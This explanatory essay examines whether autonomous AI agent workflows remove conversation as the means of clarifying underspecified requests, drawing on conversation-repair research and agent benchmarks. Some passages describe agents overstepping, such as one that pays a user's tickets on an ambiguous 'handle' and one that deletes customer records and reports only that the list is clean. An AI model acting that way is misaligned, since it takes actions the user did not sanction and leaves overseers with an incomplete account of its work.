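# Does removing conversation from AI workflows remove the main channel for clarifying intent?

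## What conversation does for a request, and which parts an autonomous workflow removes

People who ask for something usually state only part of what they want. In conversation, the rest comes out when the listener asks a question or rephrases the request, and the speaker corrects a wrong guess. AI agents increasingly work without that exchange. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a database or a mail program, to act over many steps. It often takes one instruction and continues until the job ends, with nobody available to answer questions. How much is lost depends on how much people relied on conversation to clarify intent, and on whether anything else can clarify it.

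In a constructed example, a manager at a small firm tells an agent to "clean up the customer list before Friday's mailing". The request sounds clear, but it leaves at least three things open. Many customers appear twice, and the manager has not said whether to merge the two entries or delete one. Some people on the list have unsubscribed, and the manager has not said whether to delete them. Their entries may hold the firm's only record that they want no more mail, and if they are deleted, the next import from the web shop could put them back. The manager also has not said whether to make a backup, which would matter if the agent guessed wrong about either of the other two.

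Leaving things out of a request is normal and mostly sensible. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a request for a picture which fixed every object, shadow and texture would grow towards the size of the picture itself. In their account, a good request states the essentials and leaves the rest implicit, and people go wrong mainly by leaving out the wrong things. The manager may well have forgotten that an outsider would need to hear the rule about unsubscribed people.

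An underspecified request leaves out something the listener needs in order to do what the person wants, while an ambiguous request can be read in two or more ways. "Clean up" is ambiguous because it could mean correcting entries or removing them. The request is also underspecified, because no reading of it settles the backup policy. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a relation between a request and its context. The manager's sentence may be complete for an assistant who prepared the last ten mailings but badly underspecified for a temp. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent only to "handle" a request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. Paying fits one reading of "handle", but nothing in the context favoured it over rejecting the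 request or checking with the user.

Researchers define underspecification differently. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that repair software, counts a request as underspecified only if the missing information would keep an expert from a successful solution. The request that doesn't mention a backup probably doesn't meet that standard, because a competent administrator makes one anyway. It does count as underspecified under the definition used by She and colleagues, who ask whether the request and its context settle a single course of action. Anyone comparing figures for how often requests are underspecified has to check which definition each figure uses.

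Missing and ambiguous information also harm results differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and rewrote each to remove its goal, context or constraints (the rules about what the agent may touch) or make them ambiguous. It tested five models in four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools. With full instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%, where success meant finishing the task without breaking its rules. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 13.8%, partly because agents that stopped to ask got no reply. When the constraints were missing, the agents completed 77.5% of runs but succeeded in none, compared with 33.7% when the constraints were ambiguous.

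The zero is partly a result of the design, since Huang and colleagues gave the agents access to forbidden tools and then scored them against undisclosed rules. But the contrast with missing goals seems likely to hold outside the benchmark, because a person can see that a job is unfinished, while a list with its unsubscribed customers removed looks like good work.

### The same request in three settings

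In a chat, the manager pastes the list into a window, and the chatbot may ask about the duplicates before doing anything else. It may just as well return a shorter list straight away, and the manager notices that a familiar name is missing and objects. The firm's real list hasn't changed, because the chatbot has only produced text that the manager still has to copy back. Chat therefore gives the manager a chance to check the result before using it, even when the chatbot asks nothing.

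An agent that is allowed to ask questions opens the real list itself. Anthropic describes how this can work in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent whose components other applications can use. The model calls a question tool with one to four questions, each with two to four suggested answers, and the run pauses until someone replies, however long that takes. Permission requests work the same way. If the agent proposes to delete 340 entries, the manager can allow it, allow it with changes, refuse and explain why, or suggest something else. An application can also let the manager interrupt the work or add information that the agent hasn't asked for.

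Suppose the manager schedules the job for Thursday night and goes home. This is an autonomous run, a stretch of agent work during which the agent and user exchange no messages. For runs with nobody available, Anthropic offers a setting that removes every tool that needs a person's answer, including the question tool. The software blocks any action that would have required a person's approval, unless an automatic rule allows it, and sends the model an instruction not to retry. The run then continues. Anthropic also sells scheduled cloud runs with no approval prompts, and OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes a similar way to run its Codex agent from scripts and scheduled jobs, with limits on its actions set beforehand.

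Such limits protect the data, but they do less to ensure that the agent does what the manager intended. If the software blocks the deletion of unsubscribed customers, their entries survive, and those customers may get Friday's mailing. The block prevents one wrong guess, but the agent still doesn't know what the manager wanted.

An agent that cannot ask about missing details still has to handle them somehow. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write long answers, sorts responses to underspecified requests into three categories: the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of having noticed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw a further response in software repair, where Claude Sonnet 4 compensated for missing detail by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions. On Thursday night the agent might find the notes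 from an earlier mailing and follow them. It might delete the unsubscribed customers and record that choice in its report, so that the manager can object to it on Friday. Or it might delete them and report only that the list is clean.

### Three moments and two directions

How people reach shared understanding in conversation is well studied. Common ground is what the participants take each other to know and accept. Grounding is the work of establishing that the listener has understood something well enough for the current purpose, a standard that *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls the grounding criterion. A nod is enough to confirm "Friday", but a permanent deletion seems to require clearer evidence of understanding.

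Repair is how people fix problems of hearing or understanding. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) prefers the word "repair" to "correction" because people also go back over talk that contains no audible mistake. The paper distinguishes repair that the speaker starts from repair that the listener starts, and the same distinction applies to work with agents. The agent can ask a clarifying question, or the user can correct the agent after seeing that it misunderstood.

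Either can happen before, during or after the work, which gives six places where the manager's meaning could come out.

| Moment | The agent asks | The user corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Should it merge duplicates or delete them? | The manager reads the agent's plan and strikes out the deletions |
| During the work | It comes upon the unsubscribed customers and stops to ask | The manager sees the list shrinking too fast and interrupts |
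| After the work | It reports the choice it made and asks whether that was right | The manager opens the list, misses some entries and wants them back |

"Removing conversation" can mean closing any of these. An agent that asks its questions before proposing a plan, and then works alone, loses only the middle row. An unattended run of Claude Code closes the middle row and also the agent's questions at the start, but the bottom row stays open because the user can reopen the session later and continue the conversation. A scheduled job that pipes its output straight into another program, which is one of the uses OpenAI lists for its non-interactive mode, may in practice close all six, because no person reads the result before something acts on it. Delegation can also close some of them. A main agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, and Anthropic's subagents do not have the question tool,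 so the manager could be talking with the main agent while a subagent that cannot ask anything works through the duplicates. Finding out which of these arrangements people use, and how often they step in, requires data on deployed agents.

Removing clarifying questions from an autonomous workflow is attractive because it avoids interruptions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose *LHAW* method removes information from long tasks in a controlled way, observe that a clarifying question is little trouble in a chat. In a long run, each question halts the work, adds delay and makes a supervisor switch attention from something else.

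The bottom row is a poor replacement for the other two when the agent has based all its work on a misunderstanding of the request. In conversation between people, a speaker often learns of a misunderstanding from the listener's very next reply and corrects it immediately (Schegloff, 1992, *Repair after Next Turn*). In an autonomous run, the next reply is the finished job. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes thirty actions building a quarterly report before it emerges that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones.

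They also measured the effect of delay by leaving one piece of information out of a task and supplying it in a message at a fixed point in the run, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through. Their clearest results come from a set of short tool-using tasks, where they scored the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the missing piece was the goal, that chance was 0.40 if the agent never received it and 0.80 if it had the full request from the start. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through gave 0.78. Supplying it at three tenths gave 0.50, and by seven tenths the message no longer helped.

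Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less to begin with (0.33 without it, 0.57 with the full request), but its value faded more slowly. Gulati and colleagues conclude that it stays useful until about halfway, though on these tasks the margin by then was only 0.03. The samples are small and the models date from late 2025, so the shape of the decline is more reliable than the exact figures. The agents could not ask questions in this experiment, so the figures measure how much a fact helps when it arrives, whether the user or the agent starts the exchange.

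This suggests that the manager has to say "I wanted the spellings fixed, not a shorter list" very early. "Use the list from the web shop" could come a little later and still save some of the work. A correction on Friday morning can help only as far as the agent can reverse what it has done, which may depend on the backup nobody mentioned.

### What "main channel" could mean

Whether conversation is the main channel for clarifying intent depends on what "main" means, and there are at least three ways to test it.

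By one test, conversation is the main channel if most clarification passes through it. Applying this test means counting clarifications wherever they happen, including in what people write in advance and what agents look up for themselves. But a count treats all clarifications alike. If the manager and a chatbot traded ten messages about date formats and one about unsubscribed customers, the date formats would count for more, even if the question about customers mattered more.

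Another test of whether conversation is the main channel is whether closing it harms the result most. By this test, the one message about unsubscribed customers matters more than the other ten. M R and colleagues similarly define the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, minus the best it can expect with what it already has. For many gaps, this value is zero. Pu and colleagues sort gaps by what happened when agents ran into them. Outcome-critical gaps made the agents fail consistently, and divergent gaps led to varying results. With benign gaps, the agents inferred what was missing, so removing conversation does no harm to a request that has only gaps of this kind.

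Conversation passes the third test, replacement, only if nothing else can carry the same information. It could pass the other two tests and fail this one. If the firm keeps a page of mailing rules and the agent reads it, the agent gets the fact about unsubscribed customers without the manager having to mention it.

An experiment needs careful design to separate what is lost without conversation from what can replace it. *AM-Bench* compares agents that have the information with agents that lack it, which shows the value of the information but not how best to convey it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents the same software problems in three forms: the full description, a shortened description with no chance to ask questions, and the shortened description plus a simulated user, a second language model that had the full text and answered questions. Comparing the two shortened forms shows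 what is lost when agents can't ask. Comparing the simulated user with the full description shows how well a written description can replace asking, although it assumes that the author knew what to write down, which the manager did not.

Four views compete over how much an autonomous workflow gives up.

- Conversation is the main channel, because people arrive at what a request means through questions, checks and corrections, and a workflow without them loses the chief means of getting it right.
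- Little is lost, because chatbots rarely asked clarifying questions even when they could.
- A capable agent can find out what it needs without asking, from files, records and the results of its own actions.
- The conversation has moved rather than gone, into plans and instructions before a run, approvals and interruptions during it, and corrections afterwards.

These views conflict less directly than they seem to. The claim that chatbots rarely asked questions covers only one of the two directions, so someone can accept it and still hold that users' corrections did most of the clarifying in chat. The claim about capable agents is an objection to the replacement test. It is most plausible for facts that someone has recorded, and less plausible if the rule about unsubscribed customers exists only in the manager's head. According to the last view, the channel is still open, so much depends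 on whether people use their remaining chances to step in, and whether they do so before the agent's work is too far along to reverse.

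## The view that conversation is the main channel

The case for conversation as the main channel comes from research on how people talk to each other, most of it older than language models. On this view, a speaker offers a first version of a request, the listener shows how they understood it, and the two work out together what the speaker wants. An agent that takes one instruction and starts work gets only the first version.

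### How two people settle what a request means

Clark and Brennan split every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker notes that evidence. In one of their examples, from a recorded English conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers "no". For Clark and Brennan, he hasn't managed to ask his question until she has checked it and begun to answer.

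A listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice speech but not catch the words, may catch the words but not understand them, or may understand them. The woman apparently understood the start of the question but heard the end without understanding it, so she checked it.

Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, often an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a next turn that fits what came before, or continued attention. They don't normally treat silence as a sign of success. An answer to a question shows that the question was understood and also moves the conversation along, which is why people don't go on confirming each other's confirmations forever. They stop once they have enough evidence, and how much is enough depends on their purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries read the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because a number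 that is nearly right is useless.

When an agent begins a job, its first actions serve as something like a fitting reply in a conversation. If a manager asks it to "clean up" the customer list and it starts fixing misspelt street names, that is decent evidence that it understood the request as the manager meant it. But the evidence doesn't help when the manager isn't looking.

The theory also explains why people start with rough requests. Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to keep their joint effort low, and two people can often fix a rough phrase with less effort than one person would need to perfect it. Speakers are short of time and make slips. They may also know too little about the listener to phrase the request well. This last problem is the hardest for anyone who relies on a single instruction, because more care doesn't solve it. The manager could spend an hour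 on the wording and still not know whether the agent is aware of the import from the web shop.

Once two people have agreed on what a description refers to, they can shorten it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, describe partners who repair, expand or replace a phrase until both accept it. In their task, one person described twelve abstract figures so that the other could put them in order, and each pair did this six times. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, quote a pair who at first needed 54 words and six turns to agree on a figure that looked like someone trying to climb stairs. By the last round they needed four words, beginning with "stair climber" and ending with "okay". A temp who is told to "clean up the list" hears a similarly short phrase but wasn't part of the conversation that established what it means.

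### What a medium makes cheap or costly

Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that make grounding easier or harder. They were writing about telephones, letters and early email, so the last column here extends their list to an unattended agent.

| Feature | What it means | Does an autonomous run have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both people share a physical setting and can see what the other is doing | No |
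| Visibility | They can see each other | No |
| Audibility | They speak, so timing and intonation carry information | No |
| Cotemporality | The listener receives words roughly as the speaker produces them | At most for the opening instruction, and not if the job starts hours later |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | No |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order, with no unrelated messages in between | No, because there is only one message |
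| Reviewability | The listener can go back over what the speaker wrote | Yes |
| Revisability | The speaker can revise a message before sending it | Yes |

A scheduled job keeps only two of the features on Clark and Brennan's list, the same two they give for letters and email. They drew up the list for media in which both sides can reply, so it omits the largest loss in an autonomous run, which is that the listener cannot answer until the work is over.

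Chat was already a limited form of conversation by this measure. Its nearest equivalent in their comparison is two people typing to each other at terminals, which lacks copresence, visibility, audibility and simultaneity. A manager who switches from chat to an autonomous run therefore loses less than one who switches from explaining the job to a colleague at the next desk.

Clark and Brennan also describe eleven "costs" of communicating, which people trade against each other. In live talk, the other person may think a pause means something or that the speaker has dropped out, so speakers begin before the sentence is ready and count on easy repair. In a letter, delay does no harm but repair takes a lot of effort, so a sensible writer revises before posting it. By the same reasoning, someone who hands a job to an unattended agent should word it more carefully than someone who chats. That would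 make up for part of the loss, provided people can tell where their wording is unclear.

### How often people ask, and how

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues counted how often listeners ask for a repair. They filmed relaxed conversation among families and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases, about one every 1.4 minutes. The count excludes corrections that speakers begin themselves, so repair overall must be more frequent.

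All 12 languages had the same three ways of asking for clarification. With an open request such as "Huh?", the listener signals trouble without identifying its source. With a restricted request such as "Who?", the listener identifies the part that caused the trouble. With a restricted offer such as "She had a boy?", the listener proposes an understanding for the speaker to confirm. People used the most specific type they could, and if a first attempt failed, the next tended to be more specific. "Huh?" is the easiest for the listener but usually makes the speaker repeat everything. An offer can be answered with one word. On average, the question and its answer together were about as long as the single turn they repaired.

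By that standard, "Please clarify your request" is a poor question for an agent to send the manager, and "Shall I keep the unsubscribed people on the list but mark them?" is a good one. A question delays two people talking at a kitchen table by only a second or two, but in a long agent run it can halt the work until somebody reads it.

People also ask for clarification selectively. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes an experiment in which a student showed passers-by a photograph of four kinds of flower and asked how they would describe the colour of "this flower". People either answered directly or asked which flower he meant; 45% asked when one flower stood out slightly, compared with 85% when none did.

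These findings show that people constantly use conversation to clarify what they mean, but not that most clarification happens that way, because none of the studies counted what people had settled in writing or looked up for themselves.

### Experiments that took the exchange away

In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) used people to test something close to an autonomous run. One student, the director, had a finished model of six to eight large Lego blocks and told another, the builder, how to copy it. In 28 pairs, the two could talk as much as they liked. Half of these directors could see the builder's blocks, and a low barrier hid them from the rest. Ten more directors taped their instructions, and ten builders later worked from the recordings, which they could pause and rewind.

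Pairs took 90 seconds per model when the director could see the blocks and 194 seconds when a barrier hid them. Accuracy hardly changed, with mistakes in 5 of 140 models without the barrier and 7 of 140 with it. Builders who worked from taped instructions got 39% of the models wrong, against 5% for the pairs who talked across the barrier, and they misplaced or mistook 12.5% of the blocks, against 0.8%. They were also slower, taking 245 seconds per model after the directors had spent 274 seconds recording the instructions.

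The first builder to use the worst recording got all ten models wrong. Clark and Krych gave the same recording to a second builder, who got nine wrong, so the instructions were apparently at fault. Some directors couldn't describe a model well enough even with the complete model in front of them and as much time as they wanted.

In this task, a view of the work mainly saved time, while the ability to respond to each other kept errors down. The tape removed both the builders' questions and the directors' corrections, so the jump to 39% can't be attributed to missing questions alone. Some of the films suggest that corrections prevented many of the errors. When directors could see the blocks, builders often held one over where they thought it belonged, and the director said yes or no, sometimes within half a second. On five models, the builder spoke only one word from start to finish.

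Oviatt and Cohen, in *The Effects of Interaction on Spoken Discourse*, had experts explain to novices how to assemble a hydraulic water pump. Five pairs used the telephone, five used a tape, and five typed to each other at linked terminals. The novices with tapes took significantly longer than those on the telephone. On the telephone, one person or the other confirmed something every 5.6 seconds, and these confirmations made up 18% of the talk. Without them, the taped experts couldn't tell when a description was good enough. They went on describing a piece after explaining where to put it, and sometimes introduced the same piece again as though it were new, so the novice had to work out whether there were two tubes or one. They used about as many words in total as the telephone experts, but the more an expert elaborated, the longer the novice tended to take.

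Oviatt and Cohen's later and fuller account, *Discourse Structure and Performance Efficiency In Interactive and Noninteractive Spoken Modalities* (1991), again emphasises that confirmations help make dialogue efficient. The study had five pairs per condition, so the direction of the result is more dependable than its size.

The typed condition makes these findings harder to apply to chatbots. Novices who heard spoken instructions, live or taped, assembled the pump about three times faster on average than those who typed back and forth. Spoken instructions with no chance to reply could therefore be faster than a typed conversation. Fox Tree and Clark (2013) compared spoken with typed replies while a director described shapes over video. In pairs, people who could speak arranged more cards correctly than people who had to type. In groups with two or three people arranging cards, typing did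 not reduce accuracy. Typed chat, which is what an autonomous run usually replaces, probably helps no more than talking by telephone does.

### Hearing the conversation is not the same as having it

Giving the agent a record of an earlier conversation may not make up for the missing exchange. Clark and Krych cite a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark in which people who only listened misunderstood more often than the people the speaker was addressing. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes the people in a conversation as building their understanding together, while overhearers passively receive the product. An overhearer can't pause the conversation until a point is clear, as a participant can, and has to rely on whatever explanation satisfied someone else.

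Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark studied the speaker's side. Their directors arranged the abstract figures six times with one partner and then started again with another. Some of these second partners had sat silently beside the director during the first conversation. Others had watched and heard all of it over video from the next room, had been in the same room and heard it without seeing the figures, or had been elsewhere doing something unrelated.

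The first round took 70 seconds with a new partner who had sat beside the director and 128 seconds with one who had watched by video, although both had received the same information. It took 196 seconds with someone who knew nothing, and no less time (217 seconds) with someone who had heard the talk but not seen the figures. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers hesitate to rely on what a bystander knows because they can't be sure the bystander was paying attention and drawing the right conclusions.

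An agent that reads the transcript of last month's planning chat is in a position somewhat like that of the person watching by video, as is a subagent that receives a log of what the manager told the main agent. The analogy is loose, because part of the delay came from the directors' caution, and a model can reread every line. Errors were also rare in all four conditions, since the new partners could still talk to the director. The result is therefore evidence that a shared record doesn't automatically become common ground, but weaker evidence that records are of little use.

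### Speakers misjudge how clear they have been

People who write for a reader who cannot ask questions ought to write more carefully, but to do that they have to notice what is unclear. Keysar and Henly tested whether speakers notice this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), by having them read ambiguous sentences aloud and try to convey one particular meaning. The speakers believed that their listeners had understood them 72% of the time, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon. The listeners understood 61% of the time, based on the 39% rate of misunderstanding reported in the University of Chicago Chronicle. Other people, who heard recordings and knew what the speaker had meant, estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time. Knowing the intended meaning evidently isn't enough to cause the overestimate, which Keysar and Henly attribute to the act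 of speaking.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), a later experiment in the same tradition, found a wider gap. 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sat back to back. One of each pair said phrases such as "What have you been up to?", which could express jealousy, suspicion of a surprise party, anger at someone's lateness or ordinary interest. The listener had to pick the intended meaning from four. Listeners were right 44% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Speakers estimated 70%, and listeners estimated 85%. In 61% of the rounds, both believed they had succeeded, and they were wrong in about half of those. Their confidence was only weakly related to whether the listener had understood.

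The phrases were ambiguous by design and the speakers could use only their tone of voice to clarify them, so the 44% figure is weak evidence about ordinary instructions. The misplaced confidence matters more here. A manager who feels sure that "clean up" is clear has no reason to add a sentence about unsubscribed people, and a listener who feels sure of the meaning has no reason to ask for one. Familiar language may make this worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than when listening to a Chinese dialect.

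The experiments on Mandarin speakers allowed no replies, so they model emails and one-shot instructions fairly well and conversation less well. But conversation does not always prevent misunderstanding. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites a study of hospital interns handing over patients at a change of shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify what the outgoing intern considered most important, yet the interns rated the handovers highly. Replies can even create mistakes. When a Mr Bassok spelled his surname for a travel agent over the telephone, she took the final letters, O and K, for "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Bass.

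### How much of this applies to agents

The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes doesn't carry over to agents that read typed instructions, because much of the repair in casual talk deals with trouble hearing. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that when nothing interfered, 39% of requests for repair were of the open "Huh?" kind. Background noise, overlapping speech or a second activity each raised that share to more than three quarters.

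The remaining requests, in which the listener asked about a particular part of what the speaker said, were the majority in good conditions. They concern things like who or what the speaker meant, which a typed instruction can leave just as unclear. If the firm has two customer lists and the agent cleans the wrong one, understanding the purpose of the mailing doesn't help.

Clark and Brennan's theory covers anything a person might mean, including motives, but its experimental support is much stronger for reference than for goals. The Lego and pump experiments tested whether a listener could identify pieces and put them in the right places, and everyone knew the goal from the start. The three types of repair don't distinguish questions about names from questions about motives. The hospital handovers, which concerned priorities rather than the identity of objects, are discouraging. People can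 only repair a problem that one of them has noticed. If neither the manager nor the agent thinks of the unsubscribed customers, they may never come up in a conversation beforehand. They are more likely to come up once the agent finds them in the list, which is a reason to value exchange during the work.

The building tasks were also spatial, and Clark and Krych chose models that nobody could describe as a bridge or an animal. They accept that speakers may manage without feedback when the description is straightforward. A builder facing a pile of loose blocks can't guess the model, whereas an agent has seen many customer lists and can fill many gaps with sensible defaults. This suggests that the eightfold rise in errors is too pessimistic for office work. But taped instructions failed even though the directors knew exactly what they wanted, down to the colour of each block, and the manager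 may not have decided what should happen to people who unsubscribed. Removing conversation seems likely to increase errors for agents too, but finding out by how much will require experiments on agents that cannot ask.

The most serious objection is that people coordinate well through documents. Clark and Krych raise it, noting that reporters, novelists and scriptwriters get no immediate feedback, yet readers seem to understand them. They answer that professional writers have learned, through training and experience, to write and revise in ways that prevent misunderstanding. Someone typing an instruction to an agent is probably closer to the students with the tape recorder than to professional writers. Colleagues also tend to discuss the working documents they exchange. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of two men arranging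 by email to meet at a restaurant. If one gets no answer, he may telephone the other.

This reply supports the view only in part. It explains why a casual written instruction is a weak substitute for an exchange, but it makes an exception for practised writers, who can do without immediate feedback. The case for conversation as the main channel is therefore strong by the test of harm, at least where the listener couldn't have guessed the answer. By the test of replacement, the case depends on whether users can learn to write for agents as professionals write for readers. To learn this, they would need to find out which of their earlier instructions went wrong, but the manager may never hear about the customers who got an email they had asked not to receive.

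## The view that little is lost because chatbots rarely asked

The simplest argument that autonomous workflows lose little is that they can only remove questions a model would otherwise have asked. If a chatbot would have tidied the manager's customer list without asking about duplicates or unsubscribed people, an agent that cannot ask does no worse on that count. This argument assumes that chat models rarely asked questions, and that those questions were the main way conversation clarified requests. Studies of models up to 2025 support the first assumption well. The second is much weaker because it leaves out everything users did in conversation to clarify their own requests.

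### How chat models compared with people

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's messages with those people wrote at the same points in the same conversations. The researchers took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support chats, online English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to check the human and generated messages for three "grounding acts".

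The three acts were clarifying questions, which check something the other person said; follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood; and acknowledgements, such as "I see". One way to tell the two kinds of question apart is to put "OK" in front, which sounds odd before a clarifying question. "OK. Do you mean correct the entries or delete them?" is odd, but "OK. Should I make a backup first?" is fine. A question about the manager's missing backup policy would therefore probably count as a follow-up in this study. Both kinds of question matter when a request is underspecified.

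On average, the generated messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. That average includes acknowledgements, which don't settle anything about a request. The questions alone, as shares of all messages, look like this:

| Conversations | Clarifying questions: people | Clarifying questions: GPT-3.5 | Follow-ups: people | Follow-ups: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
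| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Charity persuasion | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

GPT-3.5 hardly ever asked what someone meant. When a student described being leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", the teacher asked whether that was like a head girl, while GPT-3.5 replied that leading a class is a big responsibility.

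But the people rarely asked for clarification either, so it is risky to infer that rare questions are unimportant. A teacher may need to check a word only once or twice in a lesson, but the rest of the lesson may depend on it.

Asking more often also doesn't ensure that a chatbot asks at the right time. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask where necessary, its follow-up questions in the emotional support chats rose to 42.3% of messages, one and a half times the human supporters' rate. But the points at which it asked questions still matched poorly with those at which people did.

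### What preference training rewards

Developers usually train a chat model first on example answers and then on preferences, using pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the kind that raters chose. To see which stage caused the gap, Shaikh and colleagues put an open model, Mistral 7B, through both and tested it at ten points in each. Training on examples had no clear effect on how well the model's grounding acts matched those of people. The match got worse for all three acts as preference training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

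Their explanation is that raters judge one reply at a time. A clarifying question looks less useful than an answer, and raters never see the better answer the question might have led to.

The evidence that preference training made models ask questions in a less humanlike way is decent, but the evidence that it made them ask less often is weaker. Clarifying questions made up 0.5% of Mistral's messages before preference training and 0.9% after it, a difference within the margin of error, while follow-ups fell from 20% to 16%. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human feedback, the rate of grounding acts fell by 7% or 12%, depending on the method. The Mistral model fine-tuned only on example answers already asked for clarification far less than the human supporters did, so preference training seems to have widened a gap that mostly existed before.

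### Who did the clarifying in real chats

Role-played therapy differs from office work. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations, 55,344 from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Bing Chat. It also included 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a test set of 108 messages, but only seven of those were clarifications, so the small percentages are rough estimates.

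Models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. Users clarified in 6% of theirs, mainly to sort out what the model had written rather than to explain their own requests. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, but they asked far more follow-ups than the models did. Users in the chatbot logs wrote 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models, compared with 1.7 times as many when a person played the assistant. Instead of following up, the models often gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, doing so in 45% of their turns.

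How often users had to fix things is better evidence that the work of clarifying fell to them. About 23% of user turns in the chatbot logs either corrected a misunderstanding or reworded the same request, against about 7% with a human assistant in MultiWOZ. The tasks in MultiWOZ are different, so the comparison is only approximate. The paper attributes 18 of the 23 points to corrections, but one of its later remarks makes sense only if most were rewordings. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began with the user returning to an instruction from the previous half hour.

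The student chat logs in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) include examples of these corrections. One student wrote "no i mean without using boolean". Another wanted the model to keep a whole essay but shorten it by about 300 words. These corrections would have been hard to predict, but both students saw the need for them as soon as they saw the answer.

Trouble early in a conversation also predicted more trouble later. In WildChat, the chance that a user turn dealt with a failure was 12% at the start and 30% straight after another such turn. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. So a single correction often wasn't enough, though this doesn't show that one misunderstanding causes the next, since a difficult request could produce both.

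Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a forecaster to predict from the opening message alone whether the user would go on to correct the model, clarify something, ask a follow-up or do none of these. A model scores a point if it asks the kind of question that would pre-empt the user's next move, or if it asks nothing when no question is needed. Seven models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They scored 96% on messages that needed no question but only about 2% on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when given the forecaster's predictions of which messages needed a question.

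The 2% figure probably overstates the failure, because the forecaster was only modestly better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is guessing) and some of the messages it flagged as needing clarification don't obviously need it. One was "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people asking that would just want an answer.

### Whether 2026 models still ask as rarely

Models tested in 2026 sometimes ask when a question has an obvious gap, but they guess more often. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B, 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without naming what it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Given the incomplete versions, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Of the 471 answers they did give, 52% were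 wrong and only 27 mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged questions, but a person asked about "this chief" would nearly always ask which chief was meant.

Models ask less often when the missing information is less obvious. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5-mini had to work out which item a description referred to, and it asked for clarification in 6% of the easiest cases and 17% of the harder ones. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. None of the models asked for clarification on more than roughly 5% of the ambiguous questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of them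 recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous, so that result overstates how well they detect ambiguity. They asked even less often when given relevant passages to read.

The pattern extends beyond factual questions. Nearly all the models in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) asked fewer questions than vague programming requests needed. Gulati and colleagues found that agents differed widely, and that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions while Gemini 3 Flash asked in none. Telling a model to ask doesn't reliably help. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng found that models given this instruction asked about everything or asked vague questions.

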